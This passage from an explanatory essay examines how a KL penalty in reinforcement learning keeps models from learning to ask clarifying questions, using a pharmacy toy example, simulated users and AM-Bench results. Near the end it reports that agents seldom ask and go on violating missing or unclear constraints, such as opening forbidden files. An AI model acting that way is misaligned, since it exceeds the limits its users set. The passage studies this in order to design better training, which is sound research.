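When developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that has copied people, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty stops the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. Gao worried about the penalty's effect on calibration. In the pharmacy example, it penalises the model for asking a question that the pharmacist never asked.

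The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty, β. When the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

(the original model's probability) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the clone asks the allergy question with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. Suppose also that it chooses correctly once it has an answer. With β at 1, the best policy gives B to 96% of customers and asks only 0.03% of them. The average loss falls from 9.45 to about 4.7, which would look like good progress to anyone who didn't know that asking would bring it down to 1. With β at 0.25, the best policy asks 92% of customers.

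The experiments don't show how much this matters in practice. Acikgoz and colleagues removed the penalty so that their model could change more freely. CIGAsk kept a small one and still went from never asking to asking about 87% of ambiguous requests. But its starting model had already copied some conversations that included questions, and it drew its replies at random during training, so questions could appear and earn a reward. Neither study trained the same model with and without the penalty.

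A developer who expects the problem can reduce it by adding some demonstrations that include the missing question before reinforcement learning begins. They don't need to show exactly when to ask, since reward can teach that, but they have to make the question probable enough for the model to try it.

### Somebody has to answer

In all four studies of clarification, a program played the user. It had the right information and gave a helpful answer to every question it could interpret. In the shop, for example, the scripted customer always gave the true value of the feature the model asked about, whereas real customers sometimes misremember, lose patience, or don't know.

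The rule for when to ask can allow for some wrong answers. Suppose that a share f of the allergic customers don't know they are allergic and answer no. Asking everyone then loses an average of 1 + 10f per visit, which is still less than giving everyone B loses as long as f is below 35%. But a model that has practised only with customers who always know whether they are allergic has no incentive to learn that a "no" can be wrong. It may sell penicillin to a customer who says no but mentions that he got a rash the last time he took it.

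An agent also has to notice that there is something to ask about. In AM-Bench, the test with missing and unclear instructions, Huang and colleagues estimated that the questions agents already ask would leave most constraint violations unresolved. Agents seldom asked. Based on their other figures, even if every question had prevented a violation, about 95% of violations would have remained when the constraints were missing, and at least 89% when they were unclear.

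Better answers from users therefore can't solve much of this problem until agents ask more often. Rewarding only finished work gives agents no incentive to ask, so the reward would also have to penalise opening the forbidden files. Somebody would have to list those files, at least during training.
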